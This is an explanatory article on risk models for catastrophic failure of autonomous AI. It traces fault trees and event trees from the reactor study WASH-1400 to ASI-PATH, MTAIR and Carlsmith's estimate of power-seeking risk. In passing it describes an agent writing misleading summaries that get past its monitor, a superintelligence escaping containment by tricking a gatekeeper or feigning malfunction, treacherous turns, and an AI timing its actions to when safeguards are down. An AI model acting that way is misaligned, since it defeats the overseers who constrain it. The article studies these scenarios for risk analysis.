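# High-impact failure models for highly autonomous AI systems: how they are built and what they can and cannot show

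## Fault trees, event trees and the reactor study that made them known

A high-impact failure model is a structured account of how a rare and severe failure could come about. It sets out the events that would have to happen, how they would combine to cause the damage, and which safeguards would have to fail. Some models also assign probabilities to these steps. Engineers have built them since the 1960s for missiles, reactors and other machines whose worst accidents are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency by observation. In the past decade, researchers have begun to build them for artificial intelligence, especially for highly autonomous AI systems, which pursue goals over many steps with little human direction. A program that answers one question at a time hardly counts as highly autonomous, unlike an agent that receives a bug report, reads the code, changes it, runs the tests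 and installs the result on a company's servers.

Most of this work is concerned with loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions in laws, policy reports and research papers, and found disagreement about how capable the system must be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they could ever regain it. (The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open whether recovery is possible, while the *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as having no clear path to recovery.) They propose a scale with three levels instead. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent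 and maximally severe, with human extinction as the case they have in mind. Anyone who quotes a probability needs to say which level it refers to, because a forecaster who puts bounded loss of control at 10 per cent may not disagree with one who puts strict loss of control at 0.1 per cent.

### Three questions and a small example

Safety engineers usually define risk by three questions, which Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick set out in 1981: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They say a risk model needs both a scenario, which traces the causal steps from a hazard (the source of danger) to a harm, and an estimate of how likely and how severe that scenario is. They fairly criticize much published work on AI for going no further than measuring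 what a model can do. A score on a hacking test, for example, describes a hazard but doesn't measure the likelihood or severity of harm, so it is informative about risk only as an input to a risk model.

In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers. About twice a year, the agent issues a command that would destroy the customer database. Two safeguards, or barriers, can stop such a command. A monitor, which is a second AI model, reviews each risky command and can block it, and an engineer must approve whatever the monitor lets through. In tests, each barrier misses one dangerous command in a hundred. Engineers call this rate the probability of failure on demand.

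A fault tree works backward from an undesired outcome, called the top event, which here is the destruction of the database. The analyst identifies its possible causes and joins them with gates. An AND gate requires every cause to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. The database is destroyed only if the agent issues the command AND the monitor misses it AND the engineer misses it. If the causes are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate roughly adds them when they are small. The expected frequency of destruction is therefore 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years.

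Now suppose that neither the monitor nor the engineer reads the command itself. Both read a summary of it, and the agent writes the summary. For one dangerous command in a thousand, the summary is so misleading that neither would catch the problem. Each safeguard still misses one command in a hundred overall, so a test of either one alone looks exactly as it did before. The tree, though, has changed. Under each safeguard there is now an OR gate: the monitor fails if it misjudges an adequate summary (M) or if the summary misleads (S), and the engineer fails by a mistake of her own (E) or, again, by S. The same event sits in two places, and a line of Boolean algebra brings it out:

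(M or S) and (E or S) = S or (M and E)

The right-hand side gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that suffice for the top event. One is the command and two separate mistakes, and the other is the command and a misleading summary that gets past both safeguards at once. The chance that both safeguards fail is now about 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.00108, and the database is lost about once in 460 years. That is eleven times as often as in the first calculation, although neither safeguard's test record has changed. In a common-cause failure like this, several barriers fail for one shared reason, so the analyst cannot simply multiply their separate failure probabilities.

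An event tree models the same failure in the other direction. It starts from an initiating event, here the dangerous command, and branches forward at each safeguard depending on whether that safeguard works.

| After a dangerous command | Independent safeguards | Shared summary |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor blocks it | 0.9900 | 0.9900 |
| The monitor misses it, the engineer refuses | 0.0099 | 0.0089 |
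| Both miss it | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

With a shared summary, the engineer has about an 11 in 100 chance of missing a command that the monitor has already missed, compared with 1 in 100 in her test record. The table shows this difference, which the fault tree leaves implicit. The probability on each branch of an event tree is conditional on the events before it, so an analyst who uses the safeguard's average performance instead will get the last line wrong.

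A bowtie joins the two diagrams, with the dangerous command in the middle. The fault tree on the left shows the command's causes (such as an ambiguous instruction or a malicious one hidden in a web page) and the barriers that make it less likely, such as narrower permissions. The event tree on the right shows what follows and the barriers that stop the command or limit the damage, such as a backup that the agent cannot reach.

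The calculations so far have used single numbers that nobody would really know. Misleading summaries might accompany one dangerous command in 10,000, or three in 1,000. If each safeguard's overall record stays the same, the database would then be lost about once in 2,500 years or once in 160. Monte Carlo simulation handles many such uncertainties together. A computer draws a value for every input from its plausible range, works through the tree, and repeats this thousands of times, which gives the analyst a spread of results instead of one. The spread reflects only the uncertainty in those inputs, and more draws will not reveal a cut set that the analyst left out.

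### How Rasmussen's team built the reactor study

Bell Labs drew fault trees for the American ballistic missile program in 1962. The nuclear power field adopted them because its regulator badly wanted a figure for the probability of a major accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces the search for that figure back to the early Cold War. In 1957 a report for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people. The report's only basis for the probability was a poll of experts, and the Commission settled on something like one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Two attempts to calculate the probability in the 1960s did not help. One gave a major accident in 500 years of operation, and the other gave a probability so low that a reactor running since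 the time of the dinosaurs might have had a single accident.

In a dispute over emergency shutdown, General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. General Electric's figure looks like the result of multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities as if no single cause could disable several of them at once. Yet a common manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

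In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a full study of reactor accident risk. About sixty people worked on it for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in January 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study* that year. Engineers usually call it by its report number, WASH-1400. The team analyzed two plants in detail, the pressurized-water reactor at Surry and the boiling-water reactor at Peach Bottom, and extended the results to a hundred plants.

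Rasmussen's team had meant to use fault trees for nearly everything. They soon found that fault trees were good at giving the probability that one system would fail but poor at describing an accident in which many systems affect one another. So they added event trees, which laid out the possible sequences after an event such as a large pipe break. The sequence depended on whether electric power held, the emergency cooling worked, the systems that remove radioactivity worked, and the containment building stayed intact. With four systems that either work or fail, there are sixteen possible sequences. But nothing else on the list can run without power, so the eight sequences that begin with a power failure reduce to one.

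A fault tree then supplied the probability at each branch, under the conditions that held at that point in the accident. The safety systems lose power if alternating current fails OR direct current fails. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about two in a thousand. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid AND the plant's own diesel generators fail. The analysts broke down each failure in this way until they reached parts with their own failure records, such as pumps, valves and relays, or mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. Reactors had too short a history to provide many of these records, so the team also used records from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants. Most of the failure rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100, and the team used Monte Carlo simulation to calculate how uncertain the resulting probabilities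 were.

The Reactor Safety Study treated shared causes of failure as a greater concern than poor data. Its main defense was to reduce the number of places where a shared cause could matter. It cut about 130,000 conceivable sequences for the pressurized-water reactor to 78 by removing those that were physically meaningless, and then those too improbable to affect the total. In 51 of the 78, only a single system or component had to fail, which left 27 in which two systems might fail together from a shared cause.

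This was a real achievement, but parts of it relied on guesses. The team assumed that each safety system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a strong earthquake. Two systems would then fail together once in a million such earthquakes if their failures were independent, and once in 1,000 if they were completely dependent. Lacking anything better, the team used the logarithmic midpoint, about 3 in 100,000, with an uncertainty factor of 30 either way, though nothing known about the pumps or pipes supported that choice.

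### The estimate and the Lewis review

The team's main estimate was one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. For a hundred reactors, that means a 1 in 200 chance each year. Rasmussen had not expected so high a number. In 1973, before most of the fault-tree work, he had given the Commission a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. Wellock credits the finished calculation with ending that figure's influence on regulators' thinking.

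The sources of the risk were even more surprising. Safety design had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. For the pressurized-water reactor, Rasmussen's team estimated that large breaks would cause only about 3 core melts per million reactor-years, compared with 20 from leaks through holes between half an inch and two inches across. Rupture of the reactor vessel itself added very little to the risk. Human error added a good deal, since operators had to realign the cooling system by hand partway through an accident. The larger releases of radioactivity came mainly from the failure of two valves in series that separated high-pressure from low-pressure pipework, because one valve could fail open without anybody noticing. The team calculated that a monthly test would make the double failure about twenty times less likely. Such a finding keeps most of its value even if the overall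 risk estimate is badly wrong.

The public mostly met the study through its executive summary, which compared the risk from a hundred reactors with the risks from air crashes, earthquakes and meteorites, and made nuclear power look very safe. But the reactor accident frequency was calculated and had large uncertainties, while the others came from long historical records. Critics objected, as did Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the relevant House committee, and in July 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara.

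Lewis's group reported in September 1978 that they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were confident, though, that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated", because the data were often inadequate, nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistical procedures were questionable. They also thought the summary described the full report poorly. Still, they considered fault trees and event trees the best tools available for estimating accident probabilities, provided the data were adequate.

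The Commission's chairman sent its answer to Congress on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, but it supported wider use of the technique. It sensibly told staff that they could use such models to rank accident sequences or compare designs. They were not to use them to estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail unless the data were adequate and they could either quantify the uncertainty or defend a conservative analysis.

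Science Applications, a contractor that had worked on the study, defended the numbers in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. (EPRI is the electricity industry's research institute.) It estimated that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, but that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The study's official critics also found the error bars too narrow.

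### Three Mile Island and the record since

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the Commission's statement, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and coolant drained out as it would through a small leak. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity escaped.

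A small leak made worse by human error was the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had moved to the top of the list. Wellock calls the study prophetic about the weaknesses behind the accident. That seems right about the class of accident, but claiming more would be too much, since the team had never analyzed that plant and its trees did not allow for partial melting of a core. Still, the accident improved the method's reputation more than any review could have. The Commission drew on the study's findings in its rules and began scoring lesser reactor events as precursors of a core melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role in regulation.

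American power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts is 0.25, and there has been one. The chance of at least one is a little over one in five, so the American record does not refute the estimate. Worldwide, reactors have run for nearly 20,000 reactor-years, so the expected number is about one. Five reactors have suffered major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is a rate of one in 4,000 reactor-years, at the pessimistic edge of the study's stated factor of 5.

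The comparison is rough because Chernobyl was a Soviet design outside the study's scope, and the study did not cover Japanese plants on a coast exposed to tsunamis. The three reactors at Fukushima failed because a single wave cut off their power, so they could count as one accident or three, and an estimate that treats reactors as independent offers no good way to choose. Rasmussen's team had considered floods and earthquakes and expected both to add little to the total. The most defensible reading, which took half a century of reactor operation to reach, is that one in 20,000 was somewhat too low for the world's reactors but much closer to the truth than one in a million.

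### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The team admitted that they could not prove they had covered every important accident, but they had good grounds for thinking they had. They knew where in the plant the radioactivity was and that a large release could happen only if the fuel melted, and they understood the physics of melting. They could therefore start from melted fuel and search backward for the events that could cause it.

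A general-purpose AI system has no single central failure comparable to the melting of a reactor's fuel. The same model may write software and draft contracts, and either task can lead to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its main reservation about borrowing from reactor safety: the classical method assumes that analysts can identify the ways of failing in advance, while language models work in open-ended settings, reach their outputs by an opaque logic, and can fail in ways that hide the error. One response is to narrow the question to a single deployment. The invented server agent could be modelled with a tree because it had one job, one top event and two safeguards, but the resulting number applied only to that deployment. Adding up such numbers across everything people do with a model would require a list of possible failures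 that analysts do not have.

The lowest level of a fault tree is also hard to fill in for an AI model. Rasmussen's analysts could stop at a valve, because valves have failure records and a valve in a chemical plant is much like one in a reactor. Developers do not assemble an AI model from such parts. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, developers grow the model by fitting an enormous number of free variables to data, and have no blueprint of its internal logic to take apart. An analyst can still measure how often a whole model misbehaves in tests, but how far that rate applies to other settings is an open question that the tree cannot settle.

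Any rate the analyst finds will also soon be out of date. Rasmussen's team warned against extending their results beyond a hundred reactors and about five years because designs would improve, even though reactors take years to build and then run for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months and change the tools and permissions around them even more often, so a failure record long enough to be useful will mostly describe systems that people have stopped using.

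The reactor study's omission of sabotage matters more for AI than anything the study included. The team left sabotage out of their figures because they could find no convincing way to estimate its probability. It was a peripheral concern for a reactor, but it is central to many accounts of loss of control over AI, in which the system that might fail could also work around its safeguards. An AI system pursuing a goal that its safeguards obstruct might wait to act until one of them is down, which a faulty valve cannot do. The chance that a safeguard fails on demand would then depend partly on when the system chooses to test it.

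## Two maps of how superintelligent AI could end in catastrophe

Two risk analysts had already applied the method to AI despite these difficulties. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a fault tree whose top event is a global catastrophe, possibly human extinction, caused by an artificial superintelligence (ASI). They define ASI as an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They had a version of the model, called ASI-PATH, ready by April 2016. With no failure records to draw on, they took its structure from published arguments, many from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They left the probabilities blank because defensible values would have needed far more research.

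### Six conditions that must all hold

The scenario begins with a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own software or hardware to produce a more capable successor, which then does the same. Barrett and Baum call this process a takeoff. If it goes far enough, the resulting ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to let it dominate the world completely.

The top event requires the ASI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then act unsafely. These two conditions are directly below the top event in the tree, joined by an AND gate. Each of them requires three further conditions, also joined by an AND gate.

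| | Condition | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A takeoff to superintelligence is possible | Physics or the limits of human ability rule it out |
| P2 | Someone creates a seed AI | No project succeeds |
| P3 | Containment fails | People limit the takeoff, or restrain the ASI that comes out of it |
| P4 | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | The designers get its goals right |
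| P5 | The AI does not make its own goals safe | A very intelligent mind becomes cooperative of its own accord |
| P6 | Nothing deters it | Another agent makes catastrophe a bad bargain for it |

The first three conditions produce the advantage, and the last three produce the unsafe actions. People dispute most of them. On P5, for instance, some writers expect sufficiently intelligent minds to become altruistic for game-theoretic reasons. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues instead that almost any simple goal could be dangerous, since even a machine that only aimed to play better chess would benefit from hoarding the world's resources. On P6, Bostrom thinks that nothing could deter an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage.

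Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. The first half of their tree therefore models the loss of control, and the second half models whether that loss turns out badly. Anyone who thinks permanent loss of control is already a catastrophe can stop after P3, and will get a higher probability of catastrophe from the same inputs.

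### How the branches are filled in

Below the six conditions, the tree lists possibilities that people in the field were imagining in the mid-2010s. A seed AI could come from a new design or from whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a human brain. Emulation requires scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model. The new-design branch lists alternatives. One is an artificial general intelligence, at roughly human level or above in every respect, which might emerge from a network of lesser AIs if the internet "woke up". Another is a specialist that is worse than people at most things but good at coding and AI research. A third, neuromorphic AI, copies only part of the brain's design.

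The containment branch has two lines of defense. Takeoff limits stop the AI from becoming superintelligent, and superintelligence containment stops an artificial superintelligence (ASI) from gaining a decisive advantage. Takeoff limits must work against both a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, and a soft one. Either kind could come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Superintelligence containment fails if the developers never use it or if the ASI escapes, perhaps by tricking a gatekeeper or pretending to malfunction.

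Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either the takeoff limits or the superintelligence containment fails, but in the next sentence they require both to fail. They define containment as any measure that keeps an ASI from gaining the advantage, so both must fail and AND is the correct gate. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the overall chance of failure would be 25 per cent with an AND gate and 75 per cent with an OR gate.

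Nearly every branch ends with a catch-all node, such as "other seed AI", "other novel design" or "other failure". In a tree without probabilities, these nodes only make the list formally complete. Once an analyst adds numbers, each node needs a probability for something nobody has described, and leaving it at zero means assuming that the named causes are the only ones. The direction of the error depends on the gate. Ignoring an unnamed way to build a seed AI under an OR gate understates the risk, while ignoring an unnamed safety measure overstates it if any one measure would be enough. In both cases, the analyst has no mechanism to study and no early sign to watch for.

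Barrett and Baum also added decision nodes for actions people could choose to take. These nodes come from influence diagrams, where an arrow from one node to another means that the first changes the probability of the second. They included five interventions: boards that review the risk of research projects, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and enforcement by other AIs. The review board has a separate arrow to each kind of seed AI because it might work well against neuromorphic AI, which could need a large dedicated project, but badly against AI that emerged from the internet.

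A review board also has an arrow to the node for an ASI with no containment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 30 per cent of projects that reach superintelligence would use no containment, and that in the other projects the ASI escapes half the time. Superintelligence containment then fails with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. A board that cuts the share without containment to 10 per cent lowers this only to 0.55, because most of the remaining failures are escapes. The board's value therefore depends on how good the containment is, which is easy to miss when review boards and containment are discussed separately.

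### Doubt about the gates themselves

Barrett and Baum had the most trouble with the branch on safe goals, and they drew it twice. The first version covers two schools of thought and a catch-all for other approaches. One school wanted mathematical proof, before launch, that the AI's goals would stay safe. The other wanted trainers to steer the AI with reward and punishment as it grew, which requires a soft takeoff. Each of the three kinds of attempt can fail in five ways (nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens), either before or during takeoff. That makes thirty bottom nodes, each with its own arrow from support for safety research.

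The second version lists the safety measures themselves. Before launch, designers might give the seed AI safe goals, goals that stay stable as it improves, openness to correction during takeoff, or some other protection. They might take further measures during the takeoff. Nobody knew how these measures combined, so Barrett and Baum labelled the two gates in this diagram "AND/OR?". If any one measure is enough for safety, the goals become unsafe only when all the measures fail, and the gate is AND. If safety needs every measure, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, and the gate is OR.

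Suppose each of the four pre-launch measures has a 20 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. Under AND, the chance that pre-launch safety fails is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0016. Under OR, the same inputs give 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.59, which is almost 370 times as high.

| Chance that pre-launch safety fails | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Each measure fails 20% of the time, independently | 0.0016 | 0.59 |
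| The same, but one measure never fails | 0 | 0.49 |
| Each fails 20% of the time, always together | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second row matters to research funders. Under an AND gate, perfecting one measure solves the problem, so it makes sense to fund the most promising one. Under an OR gate, perfecting one measure barely helps, so money should go to the measures that are furthest behind. The last row shows that the gate matters less when the failures share a cause. If one misunderstanding of human values would defeat all four measures, and nothing else would defeat any of them, both gates give the same probability of catastrophe.

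Barrett and Baum suggest coding every combination of gates and perhaps giving each a probability. If AND and OR are equally likely, the first row averages about 0.30. This is a valid expected value, but it describes neither of the situations the analyst thinks might be real, and it hides the fact that they lead to opposite advice. Other arrangements are also possible. Barrett and Baum remark that safe goals may be useless unless they are also stable, and that an AI open to correction may need neither safe nor stable goals. Together, these remarks describe a mixed arrangement in which safety fails if the AI is not open to correction and its goals are unsafe, unstable or both. With the same 20 per cent inputs, and leaving out the catch-all, the probability of failure is 0.072.

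This uncertainty is more troubling than the kind Monte Carlo simulation handles. An analyst who varied the four inputs over wide ranges but kept the gate fixed at AND would get a spread of small numbers and might feel well protected.

### Locating a disagreement between two experts

Later in 2017, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy put the first numbers into the model in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used the tree to work out where Bostrom disagrees with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who shares his concern about the technology's effects but had criticized his book. They found three disputes, each at a different place in the tree.

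The first dispute concerns containment (P3). Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with undesirable values learns to hide them while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Goertzel replies that sustained deception is hard, so an AI below human level would reveal its undesirable values before it learned to hide them. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". The second dispute is about how hard it is to give an AI human values (P4). Bostrom thinks simple goals are far easier to build in than human values. Goertzel thinks values are harder to learn than most concepts but within reach of systems that already learn complex things. On P5, Bostrom expects an AI to protect its existing goals, since a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel considers it possible that nearly all superintelligent minds converge on the same values, though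 he admits people might find some versions of those values abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability and set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1. They chose the figures themselves as illustrations, then weighted each position by how plausible they found it.

| | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails (P3) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
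| Humans fail to make its goals safe (P4) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe (P5) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 overall |

The chance of catastrophe is 51 per cent using only Bostrom's arguments and 10 per cent using only Goertzel's. The treacherous turn, the most famous idea in the dispute, accounts for very little of this gap. Switching from Bostrom's view to Goertzel's on P3, the parameter it affects, divides the result by 1.2, compared with 2.25 for P4 and 1.9 for P5. The effect is small partly because Baum and colleagues allowed only a small difference on P3. They did so on the reasonable ground that containment depends on much besides detecting deception.

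The weighted result of 25 per cent is close to the 26 per cent that comes from giving both men equal weight throughout, but only by coincidence. Baum and colleagues strongly favour Goertzel on the first dispute and Bostrom on the last, and the effects roughly cancel. Multiplying the averages also assumes that the three disputes are independent. If the same man is right about all three, equal weights give the average of 0.51 and 0.10, or about 31 per cent.

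One argument against averaging comes from a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), where Barrett and Baum had warned that experts may differ because their fundamental assumptions differ, and that combining their views then hides what a decision-maker most needs to see. Bostrom and Goertzel seem to differ in this way. Baum and colleagues say that some of the inputs to the total could be off by several orders of magnitude, that the chance of anybody creating a seed AI is probably well below 1, and that positions held by neither man could move the total almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They also say that the details are worth more than the numbers.

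In Baum and colleagues' model, confining an AI should make containment less likely to fail, which lowers P3, but it may also deprive the AI of the contact with people from which it could learn their values, which would raise P4. Bostrom has favored strict isolation, and Goertzel an open project. Baum and colleagues did not estimate the trade-off, but their figures for the two men partly explain the disagreement. If strict confinement cut P3 by 40 per cent, a rise in P4 from 0.40 to 0.67 would cancel the benefit under Goertzel's figures. Under Bostrom's, the AI will probably fail to learn human values even without confinement, so P4 is already 0.90 and cannot rise enough to cancel the benefit.

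### A map of the whole argument

Four years later, a larger group set out to map the whole debate about AI catastrophe, including the assumptions built into ASI-PATH. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) introduced a series of eight posts that began in July 2021. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), followed the next June. The project grew out of Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the field's "cruxes", the disagreements that would change people's conclusions if settled.

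MTAIR is a network instead of a tree. Its nodes are contested hypotheses, such as whether advanced AI will behave like an agent with goals. An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that learning about the first should change one's probability for the second, whether or not the first causes it. MTAIR groups its nodes into modules. The early ones cover analogies (to human evolution, for example), the routes to "high-level machine intelligence", and how abruptly its abilities might grow. High-level machine intelligence is roughly AI that can do almost all the economically useful mental work people do. A later module covers mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a system that pursues goals different from those it was trained on. Another covers which kinds of safety research would change the answers.

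These modules can lead to two families of failure. In the first, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage and is misaligned, either because its AI has the wrong goals or because the people in charge do. The team tried to quantify the advantage needed. If a project makes up 1 per cent of the world economy and everything else stands still, it must double between six and seven times to outweigh the rest. At one doubling every six months, that takes a little over three years, so a project with a longer lead than that over its rivals would win without a fight. The team treated this as an upper bound on the advantage needed, since people have taken over countries by political manipulation while owning very little of them.

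In the second family, nobody gains a decisive advantage. MTAIR labels this family "loss of control", using the term more narrowly than usual. Many AI systems might pursue crude stand-ins for what people want until civilization has gone irreversibly wrong, or several of them might take power together after society has come to depend on them. In a third version, the AI systems do what their users ask, and competition between the users destroys most of what anyone values. ASI-PATH includes none of these scenarios, because every path in it passes through a decisive advantage. The MTAIR team acknowledged that this part of their model was too binary. It ignores recovery from a temporary loss of control and leaves out worlds in which only some AI systems are aligned.

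The team built the network in Analytica, a program that can carry probabilities through such a diagram, and planned to get the numbers from experts, but made little progress. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post in the series, explains why. Asking experts when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is no use if they mean different things by the term, and researchers disagreed even about what a mesa-optimizer is. The post therefore proposes a preliminary exercise in which experts sort cards labeled with the field's terms into piles and explain their groupings. The team had tested the exercise only among themselves, and they wondered whether the conceptual map might be worth more than any estimates. The 2022 report still describes an "initial" implementation that *can* take probabilities.

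They also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-range forecasts and the chance that the model's own structure was wrong, which would reduce confidence in the rest of the network's output. This acknowledges the model's limits but doesn't solve the problem, since somebody still has to estimate how much to reduce that confidence.

### How the maps have aged

Barrett and Baum's example of recent progress was IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and they completed the final version of their paper in February 2017. That June, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Since then, nobody has emulated a human brain, the internet has not become intelligent on its own, and the leading systems owe little to neuroscience. Developers trained those systems on vast amounts of human writing. ASI-PATH does not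 mention this route, which would have to go under general intelligence or "other novel design". The nearest match among the named branches is the specialist AI that is good at coding and AI research. AI companies now use their models to write software and run experiments for the next generation, although people still direct the work and the models are much broader than the specialist Barrett and Baum had in mind.

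The tree's assumptions about timing have proved less accurate than its list of technologies. Barrett and Baum divided safety work into what happens before the launch of a seed AI and what happens during takeoff. In practice, companies have released a series of models, testing and retraining between releases, and it would be hard to say which one was the seed. Nobody has proved that a large language model's goals are safe. Developers mostly reward good answers and penalize bad ones, which is close to what the second school proposed, but they do it repeatedly during ordinary product development. They have also connected their models to the internet and given them tools, rather than starting with confinement as much of the older literature expected.

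MTAIR did better in this respect. *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, its post on development routes, includes existing deep learning plus "business-as-usual" advances, hybrids with symbolic AI, and whole brain emulation. Developers have taken the first route. The team had the advantage of writing a year after GPT-3 showed what a large language model could do. Their scenarios of gradual loss of control also fit a world of many competing systems better than a single seed AI does, but that isn't evidence that such a loss will happen.

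AI progress since 2017 has clarified some of the disputes between Bostrom and Goertzel more than others. Baum and colleagues favored the sordid stumble partly because the AI of 2017 could recognize faces but was far from able to outwit people with lies. Language models can now lie fluently, so that reason no longer holds. Many AI systems have since misbehaved openly, as Goertzel predicted, but an AI that successfully hid its values would leave no such record, so the visible cases cannot show how many others there are. Language models can also describe human values very well, which supports Goertzel's view that these values are learnable. This does not settle P4, which depends on whether an AI acts on those values when it has the power to do otherwise.

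ASI-PATH's six top conditions have held up best, mainly because they include so little detail about technology. They cover only superintelligence that develops from a self-improving seed, whereas Barrett and Baum's companion chapter also allowed for people building one directly. Jackson and colleagues observe that work on catastrophic AI risk is still mostly qualitative and usually conveys uncertainty through discussion or by telling several stories. ASI-PATH and MTAIR at least tied each disagreement to a specific part of a model, where people could debate it.

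Doubt about the gates remained in 2023. Two MTAIR contributors, Sammy Martin and Aryeh Englander, later joined Lonnie Chrisman in building a smaller model based on an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Unlike MTAIR's model, it included probabilities. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) report that people who discussed the model with them saw a need to balance a pessimistic view, that survival requires many things to go right, with an optimistic view, that any one of several things going right would be enough. In Barrett and Baum's diagram, the pessimistic view would make the open gates OR and the optimistic view would make them AND. The discussants thought Carlsmith's model leaned toward the optimistic view, but they advised against simply replacing it with a pessimistic one.

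## Estimates built from a chain of premises

Martin, Chrisman and Englander modelled an argument from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities. Unlike ASI-PATH, his argument requires neither a seed AI nor a single system that dominates the world. It concerns what he calls APS systems (for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware"). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans and understand roughly what they would gain from power over people.

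| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
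| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

As in an event tree, multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the premises are related, but whoever supplies the probabilities has to account for every connection between the premises.

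The two 40 per cent estimates, for premises 3 and 5, lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power improperly under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually encounters, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many bad systems unless they deceived their testers. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of ending human power. He doubted premise 2 mainly because collections of narrow, specialized systems might do most of the work. That doubt is much weaker now that AI companies compete to sell agents, but dropping it entirely would raise the total only to 6.4 per cent.

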